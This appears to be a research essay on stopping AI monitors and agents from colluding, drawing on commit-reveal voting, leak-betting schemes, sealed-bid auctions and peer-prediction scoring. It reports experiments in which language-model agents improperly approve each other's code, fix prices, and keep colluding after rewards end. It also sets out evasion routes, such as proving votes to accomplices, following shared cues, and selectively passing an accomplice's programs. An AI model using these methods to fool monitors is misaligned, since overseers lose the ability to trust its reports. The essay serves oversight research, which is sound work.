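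Buterin notes that commit-reveal doesn't have this weakness in a purely zero-sum game between two players, such as rock-paper-scissors, because neither player gains by showing its move. He also considers letting voters replace their hashes until the window closes, so that showing a vote early doesn't prove what the final vote will be. A voter can get around that by depositing money in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) that returns the money only if the vote stays the same.

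AI agents may have a good deal to gain from commitments they can check, because their promises to each other are unreliable. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models played repeated games in which each agent planned privately, announced a move and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of the broken announcements were ones the agent had already planned to break. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as empty talk.

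One response, which the developers of Kleros considered, is to fine any juror whose random number becomes known before the opening step. Anyone who learned the number could trigger the fine by submitting it to the court before then. But a juror could prove its vote without handing over the number, using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Or, as *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* explains, the juror could sign a contract that would destroy its own deposit if it didn't vote as promised. *Vote buying resistant blockchain* proposes a ballot that leaks a secret whenever a voter proves how they voted. Anyone who learns the secret can take half the voter's deposit and send the other half to charity. A sufficiently general zero-knowledge proof would get around this penalty too.

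George still thinks commit-reveal is usually better than open voting, because most jurors are not malicious and will keep their votes to themselves. That argument is weaker for copies of one AI model, because if one copy is willing to leak its vote, the others probably are too.

An overseer who can be trusted to hold the outputs may do better to store them without publishing hashes. M1 can still tell M2 what it submitted, but M2 can't check the claim unless it can read M1's files or the record of its submissions.

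### Betting against agents that leak

Buterin proposes making it expensive for voters to leak their votes. Between the commit and opening steps, anyone may bet anonymously on how a particular voter has voted, and voters must put up deposits to cover these bets. An accomplice who learns a vote can then profit at the voter's expense, and the voter cannot prove who placed the bet.

Suppose the choices are X and Y, and let *P* be the share of all voters who turn out to have chosen X. A bettor who thinks that one voter is more likely than average to have chosen X stakes *N* coins on it. If the voter did choose X, the voter pays the bettor *N*(1 − *P*). Otherwise the bettor pays the voter *NP*. If the bettor believes that the voter chose X with probability *q*, its expected gain is

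*q* × *N*(1 − *P*) − (1 − *q*) × *NP* = *N*(*q* − *P*).

If *N* = 100, *P* = 0.6 and *q* = 1 (the bettor has seen the vote), the gain is 40 coins. A hint that raises *q* to only 0.7 still gives an expected gain of 10 coins. Someone who knows nothing specific about the voter has *q* = *P* and expects to gain nothing. Buterin suggests making each bettor bet against several randomly chosen voters at once, to help bettors stay hidden.

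The formula also shows that the bets are weakest when the whole group colludes, which is when an overseer most needs them. If everyone votes for X, *P* is 1 and the bettor gains nothing even with certain knowledge. In the refund example, when both monitors collude and write "pass", they lose nothing by leaking. With four colluders and one honest monitor, *P* is 0.8 and a bet of 100 coins earns 20.

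M2 can bet on M1's vote and still vote as agreed. If M1 makes the same bet on M2's vote, the payments cancel out. Two copies of a model that share the same aim might not care which of them holds the coins anyway. The remedy works best against colluders who are self-interested and fear being cheated.

Buterin also acknowledges that anyone can force a voter to gamble by betting against them, which makes blackmail possible. He proposes limiting each stake according to how much the bettor claims to know. For example, if *P* is 0.1, a bettor could stake $1 on a probability above 0.11 and $2 on one above 0.12.

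Voters can also be predictable without leaking anything. Buterin gives the example of people who report a currency's price from one of two known exchanges. A bettor who knows which exchange someone uses can profit by checking both. The problem would probably be worse for AI monitors, since anyone with access to the same model could run it on the same evidence and predict the verdict. If such a prediction were right 95% of the time and *P* were 0.6, a bet of 100 coins would earn 35 on average from a monitor that had leaked nothing.

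Kleros researchers considered similar bets for their court. In the forum discussion *Research on anti-pre-revelation games*, one participant asked how a bettor would know whom to bet against, since the jurors' identities were unknown. The reply was that nobody should be able to tell unless a juror leaks. The idea was still at the research stage, and Kleros had not scheduled it for its next release.

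### Whether AI agents would care about the stakes

A fine deters human jurors because they dislike losing money, but it deters an AI agent only if the agent connects the loss with something it is trying to achieve. Idowu and colleagues list possible equivalents of a fine: lower reward during training, rejected outputs, or a score that reduces an agent's chance of getting valuable work. They describe simulations of pricing programs that learn by trial and error, in which collusion fell toward zero as the penalty rose. Training had shaped those programs to respond to reward, so a language model that has finished training and reads about a fine in its instructions may respond differently.

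The closest test of Buterin's idea is a simulation that rewards colluders for reporting one another. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten agents that used language models to choose jobs from a shared pool. Small groups could collude to monopolize jobs or block the others. Every agent paid a deposit, and a colluder who anonymously reported the group received the other members' deposits. With no deposit, all three models tested colluded every time. In the setting with the least randomness, Gemini stopped colluding once the deposit reached 1,000, ten times the pay for a job, while DeepSeek needed a deposit of 2,000.

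Anonymous reporting also lowered DeepSeek's collusion rate, from 85% to 63% with a deposit of 1,000. Without a reward for reporting, larger fines did not reliably reduce collusion. DeepSeek's rate fell at first as the deposit grew, but rose again once the deposit passed 3,000, reaching 53% at 4,000. These agents clearly took the stated amounts into account, but the comparison was easy because they were colluding to earn more of the same money they stood to lose.

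Agents that were already colluding were less responsive. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) had pairs of agents check each other's code. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after seeing the complete record, which was too long for the channel between them. Rewards favored approval, and the pairs learned to approve anyway. Cahyono then resumed 15 such pairs for each of three models and deducted 10 points for every improper approval.

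| Share of rounds in which both agents approved improperly | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 10-point penalty, not explained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |

The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect on any model, and the message produced a large drop only in GPT-6-Luna. These agents were following a habit under a rule they could not satisfy, not trying to deceive anyone for their own ends, so the result provides little evidence about how schemers would weigh a penalty. It does suggest that an overseer should not expect deducting points to work on its own.

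Liu and colleagues built the penalty into the game from the start, while Cahyono introduced it after collusion had become routine, which may explain part of the difference in results. The agents in both experiments had no goals outside the game. A monitor with its own reasons for letting a faulty program pass would compare the 40 coins it expects to lose by leaking with the value it places on the deception, and the overseer does not know that value when setting *N*.

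## Sealed bids and repeated play

Sellers have long used sealed bids to make competitors commit before they observe, so there is much more real-world evidence on the idea from auctions than from AI. Bidders who collude form a bidding ring, agreeing not to compete so that one of them can buy cheaply. In an open ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and everyone can follow the bidding. In a sealed first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

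### Why a ring holds in one auction and breaks in another

Suppose A values an item at 100, B values it at 90, and the seller will not accept less than a reserve price of 50. If they compete in an open auction, B drops out at 90 and A wins for about 90, gaining 10. They would do better as a ring, in which B stays out, A pays 50, and A gives B part of the savings afterward.

In the open auction, B gains nothing by cheating. If B starts to bid, A sees it and keeps bidding until the price passes 90 and B has to stop. A still wins, and B loses its share of the savings. In a sealed first-price auction, A must bid 50 to get the item for 50. B can bid 51, win and gain 39, and A finds out too late to respond.

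In *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, Robinson (1985) used this argument to show that cartels are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed first-price ones. He suggested that this may help explain why sellers use sealed bids so often. According to Hinloopen and Onderstal, ascending and first-price auctions are the two most common kinds.

A ring can try to pay its members not to cheat in the sealed auction, but this is expensive. The deal saves A 40, because A pays 50 instead of 90. But B could gain 39 by cheating, so A has to give B at least that much. This leaves A with at most 11, only 1 more than it would gain by competing. If a third bidder also valued the item at 90, A would have to pay B and the third bidder at least 39 each, and the total of 78 is more than the 50 A gains from winning.

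Sealing the bids is not enough to break up the ring. In a second-price auction, the bids are also sealed, but the winner pays the second-highest bid, or the reserve if nobody else bids. A can bid its full 100 and still pay only the reserve of 50 if B stays out. If B cheats by bidding 90, A still wins.

| Auction | A's bid under the deal | If B keeps the deal | If B cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ascending | As high as necessary, up to 100 | A pays 50 | A pays about 90, B gains nothing |
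| Sealed, second-price | 100 | A pays 50 | A pays 90, B gains nothing |
| Sealed, first-price | 50 | A pays 50 | B pays 51 and gains 39 |

The first-price rule works because A has to commit to a weak bid before it knows whether B has kept its word. Under the other two rules, A can protect itself at no cost.

Laboratory experiments suggest that the difference between formats may be smaller in practice. In *Collusion Through Communication in Auctions*, Agranov and Yariv let people talk before bidding and, in some auctions, pay each other, but no promise was binding. Talk alone lowered prices only a little. When people could also make payments, more than 70% of auctions ended near the minimum price. The effects were similar in each auction format, whereas by Robinson's argument a first-price auction should resist collusion much better than the others.

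### Signals in open auctions

Open bidding also gives competitors a way to communicate. In the 1990s the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold radio licenses in ascending auctions that covered many regions at once. In 1996, the telephone companies US West and McLeod were competing for license number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands of dollars. US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378, both ending in the Rochester license number, for two licenses in Iowa that McLeod had been winning. McLeod understood the threat and stopped bidding for Rochester.

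The FCC fined another bidder, Mercury PCS, $650,000 in 1997 for ending its bids with digits that revealed its strategy. The economists Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz later studied the 1996–97 auction and found that only a small fraction of bidders regularly used such codes or retaliated against rivals. But those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it than others. The FCC has since made bidders choose from a list of permitted amounts, so they can't encode messages in the last digits of their bids.

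*Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency* (Das, Sarkar and Jadhav, November 2026) reports code bidding on e-NAM, India's online agricultural market, where small groups of traders bid openly for one lot of vegetables after another. Code bidding here means using bids to divide the lots between traders without direct communication. For example, if one trader bids 100 for the first lot and 120 for the second, another can bid 111 for each and win only the first.

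Das and colleagues looked for signs of collusion in the bids for eight crops at two markets in West Bengal. They reasoned that competition should push the second-highest bid above the average bid. Their statistical comparison showed the opposite for seven of the eight crops, which they treat as strong evidence of collusion.

This is weak evidence, because the lots attracted only two or three bids on average. With two bids, the second-highest is also the lowest, so it falls below the average however hard the traders compete. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could be purely mechanical when bids are few. They also had no sealed auctions for comparison.

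US timber sales allow a better comparison, because the Forest Service sold similar tracts in both open and sealed auctions during the 1980s and sometimes chose the format at random. In *Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions* (2011), Athey, Levin and Seira found that sealed auctions attracted more small logging firms and that those firms won more often. Sealed auctions also raised roughly 10% more money than open ones in the forests along the Idaho-Montana border, but about the same amount in California.

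Extra bidders can raise prices even if nobody was colluding before, so Athey and her co-authors estimated what competitive firms would have paid in the open auctions. In California, their estimates matched the actual prices. In the northern forests, actual prices were lower than estimated, and mild collusion among the large sawmills could account for the difference. Sealed bids therefore seem to have helped where the evidence points to a bidding ring, partly by attracting firms outside it.

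### What colluders learn from past bids

In a single sealed auction, an agent cannot punish another for breaking an agreement to collude. If the two meet again, it can do so in the later auction, because hiding current bids does not stop agents from responding to past ones.

Suppose A and B both value each item at 1, and a ring lets the winner pay almost nothing. They take turns winning. Let *γ* be the value today of one unit gained in the next auction. A patient bidder has a *γ* close to 1. The bidder whose turn it is to lose can look forward to winning the next auction, the one two auctions after that, and so on. Those wins are worth

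*γ* + *γ*³ + *γ*⁵ + … = *γ*/(1 − *γ*²).

If it cheats, it gains 1 now, but the ring collapses and later competition leaves it with almost nothing. It therefore keeps the deal if *γ*/(1 − *γ*²) is at least 1, which requires *γ* to be about 0.62 or more. A program that bids thousands of times a day can easily have a *γ* that high.

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) works through this case and points out that taking turns requires only that bidders know who won. With two bidders, each can tell from its own result, so the seller cannot hide it. The ring could instead have both bidders submit the same low bid every time and let chance decide the winner. That requires less patience, with a *γ* of about 0.5. But each bidder would lose half the time even if neither cheated, so it would have to see the other's bids to distinguish cheating from bad luck.

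Publishing past prices can make this kind of monitoring easy. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. It hoped that better-informed customers would bargain harder. Within a year, average prices for those grades had risen by 15 to 20%. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) rejected a business upturn and a capacity shortage as explanations. They concluded that publication had weakened competition because each firm could now see whether its rivals were giving secret discounts.

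European regulators have acted on the same concern. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which container shipping companies announced price increases they were not bound to carry out. The European Commission had the companies stop these announcements, without fining them, so that each would be less certain of what the others would charge.

However, Agranov and Yariv generally found less collusion in repeated auctions than in their experiments where bidders could talk and pay each other, so people do not readily collude tacitly just because they meet again.

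### Bidders that learn by trial and error

In simulated auctions, Banchio and Skrzypacz found that bidders colluded more easily when they knew less about one another, the reverse of the pattern described so far. Their bidders used Q-learning, in which a program estimates how much each possible action will earn in the long run. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another at random, and updates its estimate for whichever action it took.

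Two such programs bid repeatedly for items worth 1 to each. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and after each auction they learned only whether they had won and what they had earned. They could not communicate and kept no record of each other's bids. In a single auction between rational bidders, both would bid 0.95. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. Average revenue per auction was 0.95 under the second-price rule but only 0.24 under the first-price rule.

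The low first-price bids are a form of tacit collusion, although neither program was trying to punish or reward the other. Suppose both bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One then tries 0.35 by chance, wins every time and earns 0.65. The other starts losing, experiments and eventually settles on 0.35 too. Each again wins half the time but earns only 0.325 on average. Neither has recently updated its estimate for 0.30, which still reflects the period when both bid that amount. Bidding 0.30 therefore looks better than bidding 0.35, and both programs tend to drift back to it.

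Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations. Restricting the programs to neighboring bids barely changed the results, which suggests that they were not missing profitable higher bids because they explored too widely. Programs in second-price auctions that started at 0.40 and explored enough climbed back to the competitive level, which suggests that they did not bid high simply because they had never discovered low bids. The main difference seems to be that a winner in a first-price auction can earn more by lowering its bid to just above its rival's. In a second-price auction, lowering a winning bid does not change the price, so the winner gains nothing by bidding less.

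The researchers then told each program, after every first-price auction, the lowest bid that would have won. The programs used this to update their estimates for every possible bid. When the rival bids 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing, so the program's estimate for 0.30 falls and it has no reason to return to that bid. Bids rose to about 0.90, close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved display advertising on Ad Manager from second-price to first-price auctions.

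This result contradicts the simple case for secrecy, which treats all information about rivals as useful to colluders. In both versions of the experiment, neither program could see the other's current bid, and the versions differed only in the feedback the programs received after each auction. Sealing the bids stops a bidder from adapting its bid to its rival's current one, but it still allows feedback afterward, from which the bidder can learn that competing would have earned it more.

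The same feedback could have the opposite effect on programs that remember recent bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that such programs might use it to take turns winning. The programs tested could not do that, because each kept only a table of 19 estimates.

The result also depends on which learning programs are bidding and how they are set up. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the collusion, but it was not robust when two Q-learning programs used different settings. It also disappeared when a Q-learning program faced other common kinds of learning program. They conclude that this kind of collusion is uncommon. It may still be a concern among copies of one AI, which are likely to learn in the same way.

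### Language models as sellers

Unlike these programs, language models can talk, plan and remember earlier rounds. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when sellers can exchange messages. In a double auction, buyers submit bids while sellers submit asks, the lowest prices they will accept. Five buyers each valued one lot of metal at $100 and five sellers each valued one at $80, so the competitive price was $90. All ten were copies of GPT-4.1.

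The market ran for 30 rounds. After each round, the agents saw the results, and they could carry notes forward. In half of the 20 sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the others, which they read in the next round. Nobody told the sellers to collude.

Sellers who could send messages kept their asks above $90 on average, and their asks grew more alike over time. Without messages, asks were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds. Blocking messages weakened the collusion, but the models' private reasoning still showed some interest in coordinating.

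Higher asks did not clearly earn the sellers more. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the margins of error overlap. Total profit was about $451 with messages and $613 without, though these estimates are even less certain. Sellers who hold out for a high price also lose some sales.

Pressure from the sellers' CEO affected prices more than the messages did. In another version, the CEO threatened in a note to decommission any seller that did not maintain healthy profit margins, and the average trade price rose to $96.26. Agrawal and colleagues also added an overseer (a separate model that read the sellers' messages) and warned the sellers that they could lose their trading licenses. This lowered the average price to $86.24 without the CEO's note, but with the note the price was still $96.16.

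Seeing past bids does not by itself make language models collude. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play 15 rounds of sealed-bid auctions and showed it all the bids from earlier rounds. In first-price auctions, its bids differed from the theoretical optimum by an average of 25% in both the first five rounds and the last five. In one-off auctions, most of GPT-4o's errors were bids above the optimum, so a drift toward lower, collusive bids should at first have narrowed that gap. But 15 rounds is a short time to develop tacit collusion, and each bidder's value for the item changed every round, which makes a rival's low bid harder to interpret.

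### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Changing the incentives may not be enough to stop agents that have already learned to collude. In the same October 2026 study, Cahyono went beyond testing penalties on pairs of agents that improperly approved each other's code. He waited until each pair had colluded twice, then removed the reward, one of the partners, or some of the agents' memory. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents approved improperly.

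| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops without notice, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops without notice, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion. The agents' memory could sustain it afterward. Deleting part of that memory often failed to stop the collusion because different models relied on different parts. Deleting past messages was enough for GPT-6-Luna, but DeepSeek kept colluding whichever single part Cahyono removed.

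In a small follow-up, five GPT-6-Luna pairs kept only their most recent rounds in memory. With two rounds of memory, they stopped colluding as soon as the reward ended. With five, collusion faded as the rewarded rounds dropped out of memory. Ten rounds after the reward ended, pairs with full memories were still colluding in 72% of rounds. Agents that start each task with a fresh context may be much less prone to this kind of habit than agents that keep long histories.

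Cahyono also replaced one partner with a fresh agent. After the reward stopped, the remaining colluder still approved improperly in 73% of its verdicts in GPT-6-Luna runs, 99% in DeepSeek runs and 56% in Gemini runs. The newcomer never did, so the pair no longer colluded. When the reward continued, many newcomers learned to collude too. Collusion returned within five rounds in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs in which both agents were fresh. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. By contrast, Q-learning programs that set prices tend to stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to its old one.

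The habit did not extend to lying when, in a separate test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete record that the rules required. The partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no", yet none of the 60 answers from colluding agents was a lie. Collusion was also less persistent when GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code. In the database task, telling them that the reward had stopped nearly ended the collusion.

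Cahyono tried to repeat the experiment in the double auction designed by Agrawal and colleagues, but it was not a usable test because trades in most sessions were already near the competitive price and no seller could gain by undercutting the others. However, sellers whose memories he had wiped read the public record of trades and carried on at the last price. An overseer who resets agents' memories would therefore also have to consider what the agents can read about the past.

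The most reliable remedy in the code-checking experiment was to lift the limit that had originally caused the collusion by keeping agents from sending their complete records. When Cahyono lifted it and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding approved that work in only 2 of 135 cases. This worked because the agents had no other reason to collude. Schemers would have another reason, so making a rule easy to follow would not be enough to stop them.

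### What sealing costs

Sealed bids also prevent honest bidders from learning from one another. Suppose three companies bid for an oil field that is worth 25 to any of them, and their engineers estimate its value at 15, 25 and 35. The company that estimates 35 bids 30, wins and loses 5. Economists call this the winner's curse. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high. In an open auction, the most optimistic company could have seen the others drop out early and lowered its own estimate.

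Language models also suffer from the winner's curse. Shah and colleagues tested five models in sealed auctions for items worth the same unknown amount to every bidder. They measured error by comparing bidders' profits with what they would have earned by bidding as theory recommends. All five did worse under the first-price rule than the second-price rule. Errors were 60% and 41%, respectively, for GPT-4o, and 30% and 15% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model that bid almost perfectly when it knew what an item was worth to it. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

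Because both formats were sealed, that comparison does not show how much of the error came from not seeing rivals. Another of their experiments, in which each bidder knew its own value, suggests that seeing rivals may matter less than deciding in small steps. GPT-4o's bids were off by 10.7% in sealed second-price auctions. When the price rose step by step and the model only had to decide whether to stay in, the error was 0.8% if it could see rivals leave and 0.5% if it could not. An overseer could therefore hide bidders' moves from each other and still make the decision easier. But such an auction would not break up a bidding ring, because the winner pays only the price at which its last rival leaves.

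Sellers can lose money too. In theory, first-price auctions earn less than open or second-price ones when one bidder's high value makes high values more likely among the others. In *Open vs. Sealed*, Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026) estimated the difference for auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, where traders compete to profit from the order in which transactions are processed. In their simulations with five bidders and moderately related values, open and second-price auctions earned 17% more than first-price ones. For a year of real transactions, they estimated a loss of $10 million to $18 million.

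In this model, sealed second-price auctions earned as much as open ones, so the loss comes from the first-price rule, which also tempts ring members to cheat.

If open auctions earn 17% more, a seller who switches to first-price bidding gives up about 15% of its revenue. In the example with A and B, a ring in the open auction costs the seller 40 out of 90, or about 44%. By this rough calculation, the switch is worthwhile if the chance of a ring is above about one in three. This assumes that first-price bidding always breaks the ring, which is doubtful when the same bidders meet repeatedly.

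## Scoring sealed reports against one another

A company that bids too much for an oil field loses money, but an AI monitor that wrongly calls a program safe faces a penalty only if the overseer finds out. Overseers often rely on monitors because they can't check the programs themselves. Peer prediction is a way to reward honest reports when nobody knows the correct answers. Each agent reports without seeing the other reports, and the overseer rewards it based on how its report relates to a peer's.

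Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, developed the method for people who review things such as products, research papers and grant proposals. It works because two people who examine the same thing notice some of the same features, so one honest report helps predict another.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose monitors A and B test the same programs and answer yes or no to whether each one is safe. Half the programs are safe. Each monitor's test is right 80% of the time, and the two tests err independently. The overseer pays each monitor 1 whenever their answers match. If both report their results honestly, they match when both tests are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so each earns 0.68 per program on average. If both always say yes, each earns 1 per program without running the tests.

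Rewarding agreement can also give a monitor a reason to lie when its partner is honest. Suppose only 10% of programs are unsafe, and A's test flags a program. The flag is probably a false alarm, and there is only a 38% chance that B's test flags the program too. A is therefore more likely to match B's report by calling the program safe. Miller and his co-authors give the example of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would discourage an honest complaint.

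They solve this by turning each report into a forecast of the peer's report and rewarding accurate forecasts. If A says no, the overseer calculates a 38% chance that B will say no too. If A says yes, that chance is 22%. The overseer then applies a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the highest average score for stating its real beliefs. One such rule sets the score to the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to B's actual report. When A's test flags a program, A scores −0.67 on average for saying no and −0.74 for saying yes. The overseer can add a constant to make the scores positive. So if B is honest, A does best to be honest too, which makes honesty a Nash equilibrium.

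But honesty is not the only equilibrium. Two monitors that always say yes score −0.24 per program under this rule, while honest ones average −0.56. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier proof about methods that use only two agents' reports on a single yes-or-no question. Any such method that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an equilibrium that reveals nothing and gives higher scores.

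### Why the reports must be sealed

The forecast gives A a reason to be honest only if A doesn't know what B reported. If A can read B's "yes", A scores highest by also saying yes, whatever the result of its own test, so its report adds no information.

Miller and colleagues allow agents to report in turn and read earlier reports, provided that the overseer scores each report against a later one. The last agent has no reason to be honest because no report follows its own. This removes the previous agent's reason too, and so on back to the first. They therefore suggest keeping the final three reports hidden until all are in. With ten agents, the overseer scores the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth.

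A commit-reveal scheme could keep the reports hidden, but an agent could still privately show its report to the agent whose score depends on it. Miller and his co-authors propose choosing each agent's peer at random after all reports are in, so that colluders don't know whom to match. This helps when most agents are honest, but not if everyone has agreed on the same answer.

### Correcting for constant answers

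If both monitors answer "yes" about every program, their answers match even when compared across different programs. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses this fact to remove the reward for constant answers to yes-or-no questions. In the two-monitor example, the overseer awards 1 point if A and B give the same answer about one program, then subtracts 1 point if A's answer about a second program matches B's answer about a third. The monitors don't know which programs will be used for the reward and which for the penalty.

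If half the programs are safe, as before, honest answers about different programs match half the time, so answering honestly scores 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. Always saying yes scores 1 − 1 = 0. The table also shows three ways of lying that the correction does not deter.

| What both monitors do | Match on the same program | Match on different programs | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
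| Always say yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reverse every honest answer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Follow a shared cue | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pass an accomplice's programs, otherwise answer honestly | 0.712 | 0.505 | 0.207 |

A shared cue is anything both monitors can see that varies from program to program. For example, both might say yes whenever the file name has an even number of letters. If half the programs have such names, the monitors earn 0.5, as much as two honest monitors whose tests never fail. When one monitor follows the cue, the other earns nothing by being honest, so neither has a reason to stop. Copies of one model might not need to agree on the cue in advance.

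Schemers would probably prefer to lie selectively. In the last row, a tenth of the programs come from an accomplice, and both monitors recognize them and pass them all. This brings a higher reward than complete honesty. If A lied this way while B stayed honest, A's reward would fall to 0.162. The correction therefore discourages a monitor from lying alone but rewards two that tell the same lie.

Shnayder and colleagues prove that no pair of strategies can earn more than honesty under this rule when the answers are yes or no and the agents' test results tend to agree. The proof assumes that agents can tell tasks apart only by their test results. Each agent must also receive the tasks in a different random order, which stops the agents from using a task's position as a cue but doesn't stop them from using something inside the task. Shnayder and colleagues consider reversed answers unlikely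 in practice because reversing takes coordination and pays no better than honesty. That is reasonable for agents who want only the payment, but schemers who want unsafe programs approved would have another reason to reverse their answers.

When answers are on a scale and nearby grades tend to occur together, two graders can also raise their scores by agreeing to report every 2 as a 1. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given one another. The simple rule prevented this trick on about a third of the questions with three possible grades and on none with more. Their version also rewards pairs of different grades that occur together more often than by chance, so graders gain nothing by merging grades.

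### Occasional checks and outside motives

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) argues that peer prediction can make things worse, because agents can skip the work and coordinate on something easy to observe, such as a label or picture. It proposes that a trusted evaluator check a random sample of the reports. Agents whose reports are not checked receive a fixed payment that doesn't depend on other agents' reports.

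Suppose the overseer checks one program in ten and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer on a checked program or any answer on an unchecked one. An honest monitor then receives an average reward of 0.98, and one that follows a meaningless cue receives 0.95. The gap is small, but the overseer can widen it by increasing the rewards, and the monitors can't close it by agreeing with each other. This method requires someone who can find the correct answer at least some of the time.

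Peer prediction usually also assumes that agents care about their reports only because of the payments. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly rule out a reviewer who wants to send a restaurant more customers. Miller and colleagues suggest overcoming such motives with larger payments. In the 50-50 example, if B is honest, lying about one test result lowers A's chance of a match from 0.68 to 0.32, a drop of 0.36. If A values getting an unsafe program approved at 9, the overseer must pay more than 9 / 0.36 = 25 per match. The overseer rarely knows that value, and if both monitors were passing an accomplice's programs, larger payments would backfire by also increasing the extra pay they get for doing so.

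With at least three agents, the overseer can also deduct each agent's payment from another's, so the payments always sum to zero. The group as a whole then can't make money by colluding, but it can't lose any either, which leaves schemers free to pursue their other aims.

### Language models that judge one another

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had one model answer questions while three others separately judged whether each answer was correct. All four models had about seven billion parameters. The judges adjusted their verdicts over ten rounds to increase a peer-prediction score, without anyone retraining the models or supplying the correct answers.

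The score uses a table of how often two judges both say yes, both say no, or disagree in either direction. The table's determinant is the share of yes-yes pairs times the share of no-no pairs, minus the product of the shares for the two kinds of disagreement. For the honest monitors in the example, that is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. If either judge always says yes, the determinant is 0. The overseer splits the tasks into two sets and multiplies their determinants, so the expected payment is proportional to the square of the determinant.

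The judges' majority vote was more accurate than the best of four other methods on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best other method | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The judges also became much more alike. On ARC-Challenge, they started with accuracies of 83%, 57% and 60% and all finished between 85% and 86%. Convergence is good when the judges converge on the truth, but none of them was trying to deceive in this experiment.

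Chen and colleagues prove that, with at least two judges and four tasks per round, honesty is each judge's best strategy whatever the others do, and that under further assumptions the judges' strategies converge to an honest equilibrium. They describe the design as discouraging collusion, but their proof assumes that the judges choose their strategies independently and that, once the correct answer is known, one judge's report gives no further information about another's. A shared cue violates the second assumption. In the two-monitor example, it raises the determinant from 0.09 to 0.25 and increases the expected payment nearly eightfold.

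Chen and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the judges run separately. Separate runs prevent copying, but models with similar training can still make the same mistakes. Two of the three judges came from the Qwen family, and one of those was the model that had written the answers.

### A weak model as scorekeeper

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) extends the method to long written answers, which rarely match word for word. A small model, called the expert, predicts B's answer twice, once with A's answer and once without it. A's score is how much A's answer raises the log probability that the expert assigns to B's actual answer. The expert first receives three earlier questions with both models' answers, and its prompt describes A and B as students who can't see each other's work.

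In the two-monitor example, an expert that knew the monitors' habits would score honest answers at about 0.07 on average, constant answers at 0, and answers based on a shared cue at 0.69.

Qiu and colleagues tested the score as a training signal on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. The scores came from four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert model about one-sixtieth of their size. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a seven-billion-parameter model, much larger than the expert, grade the answers directly.

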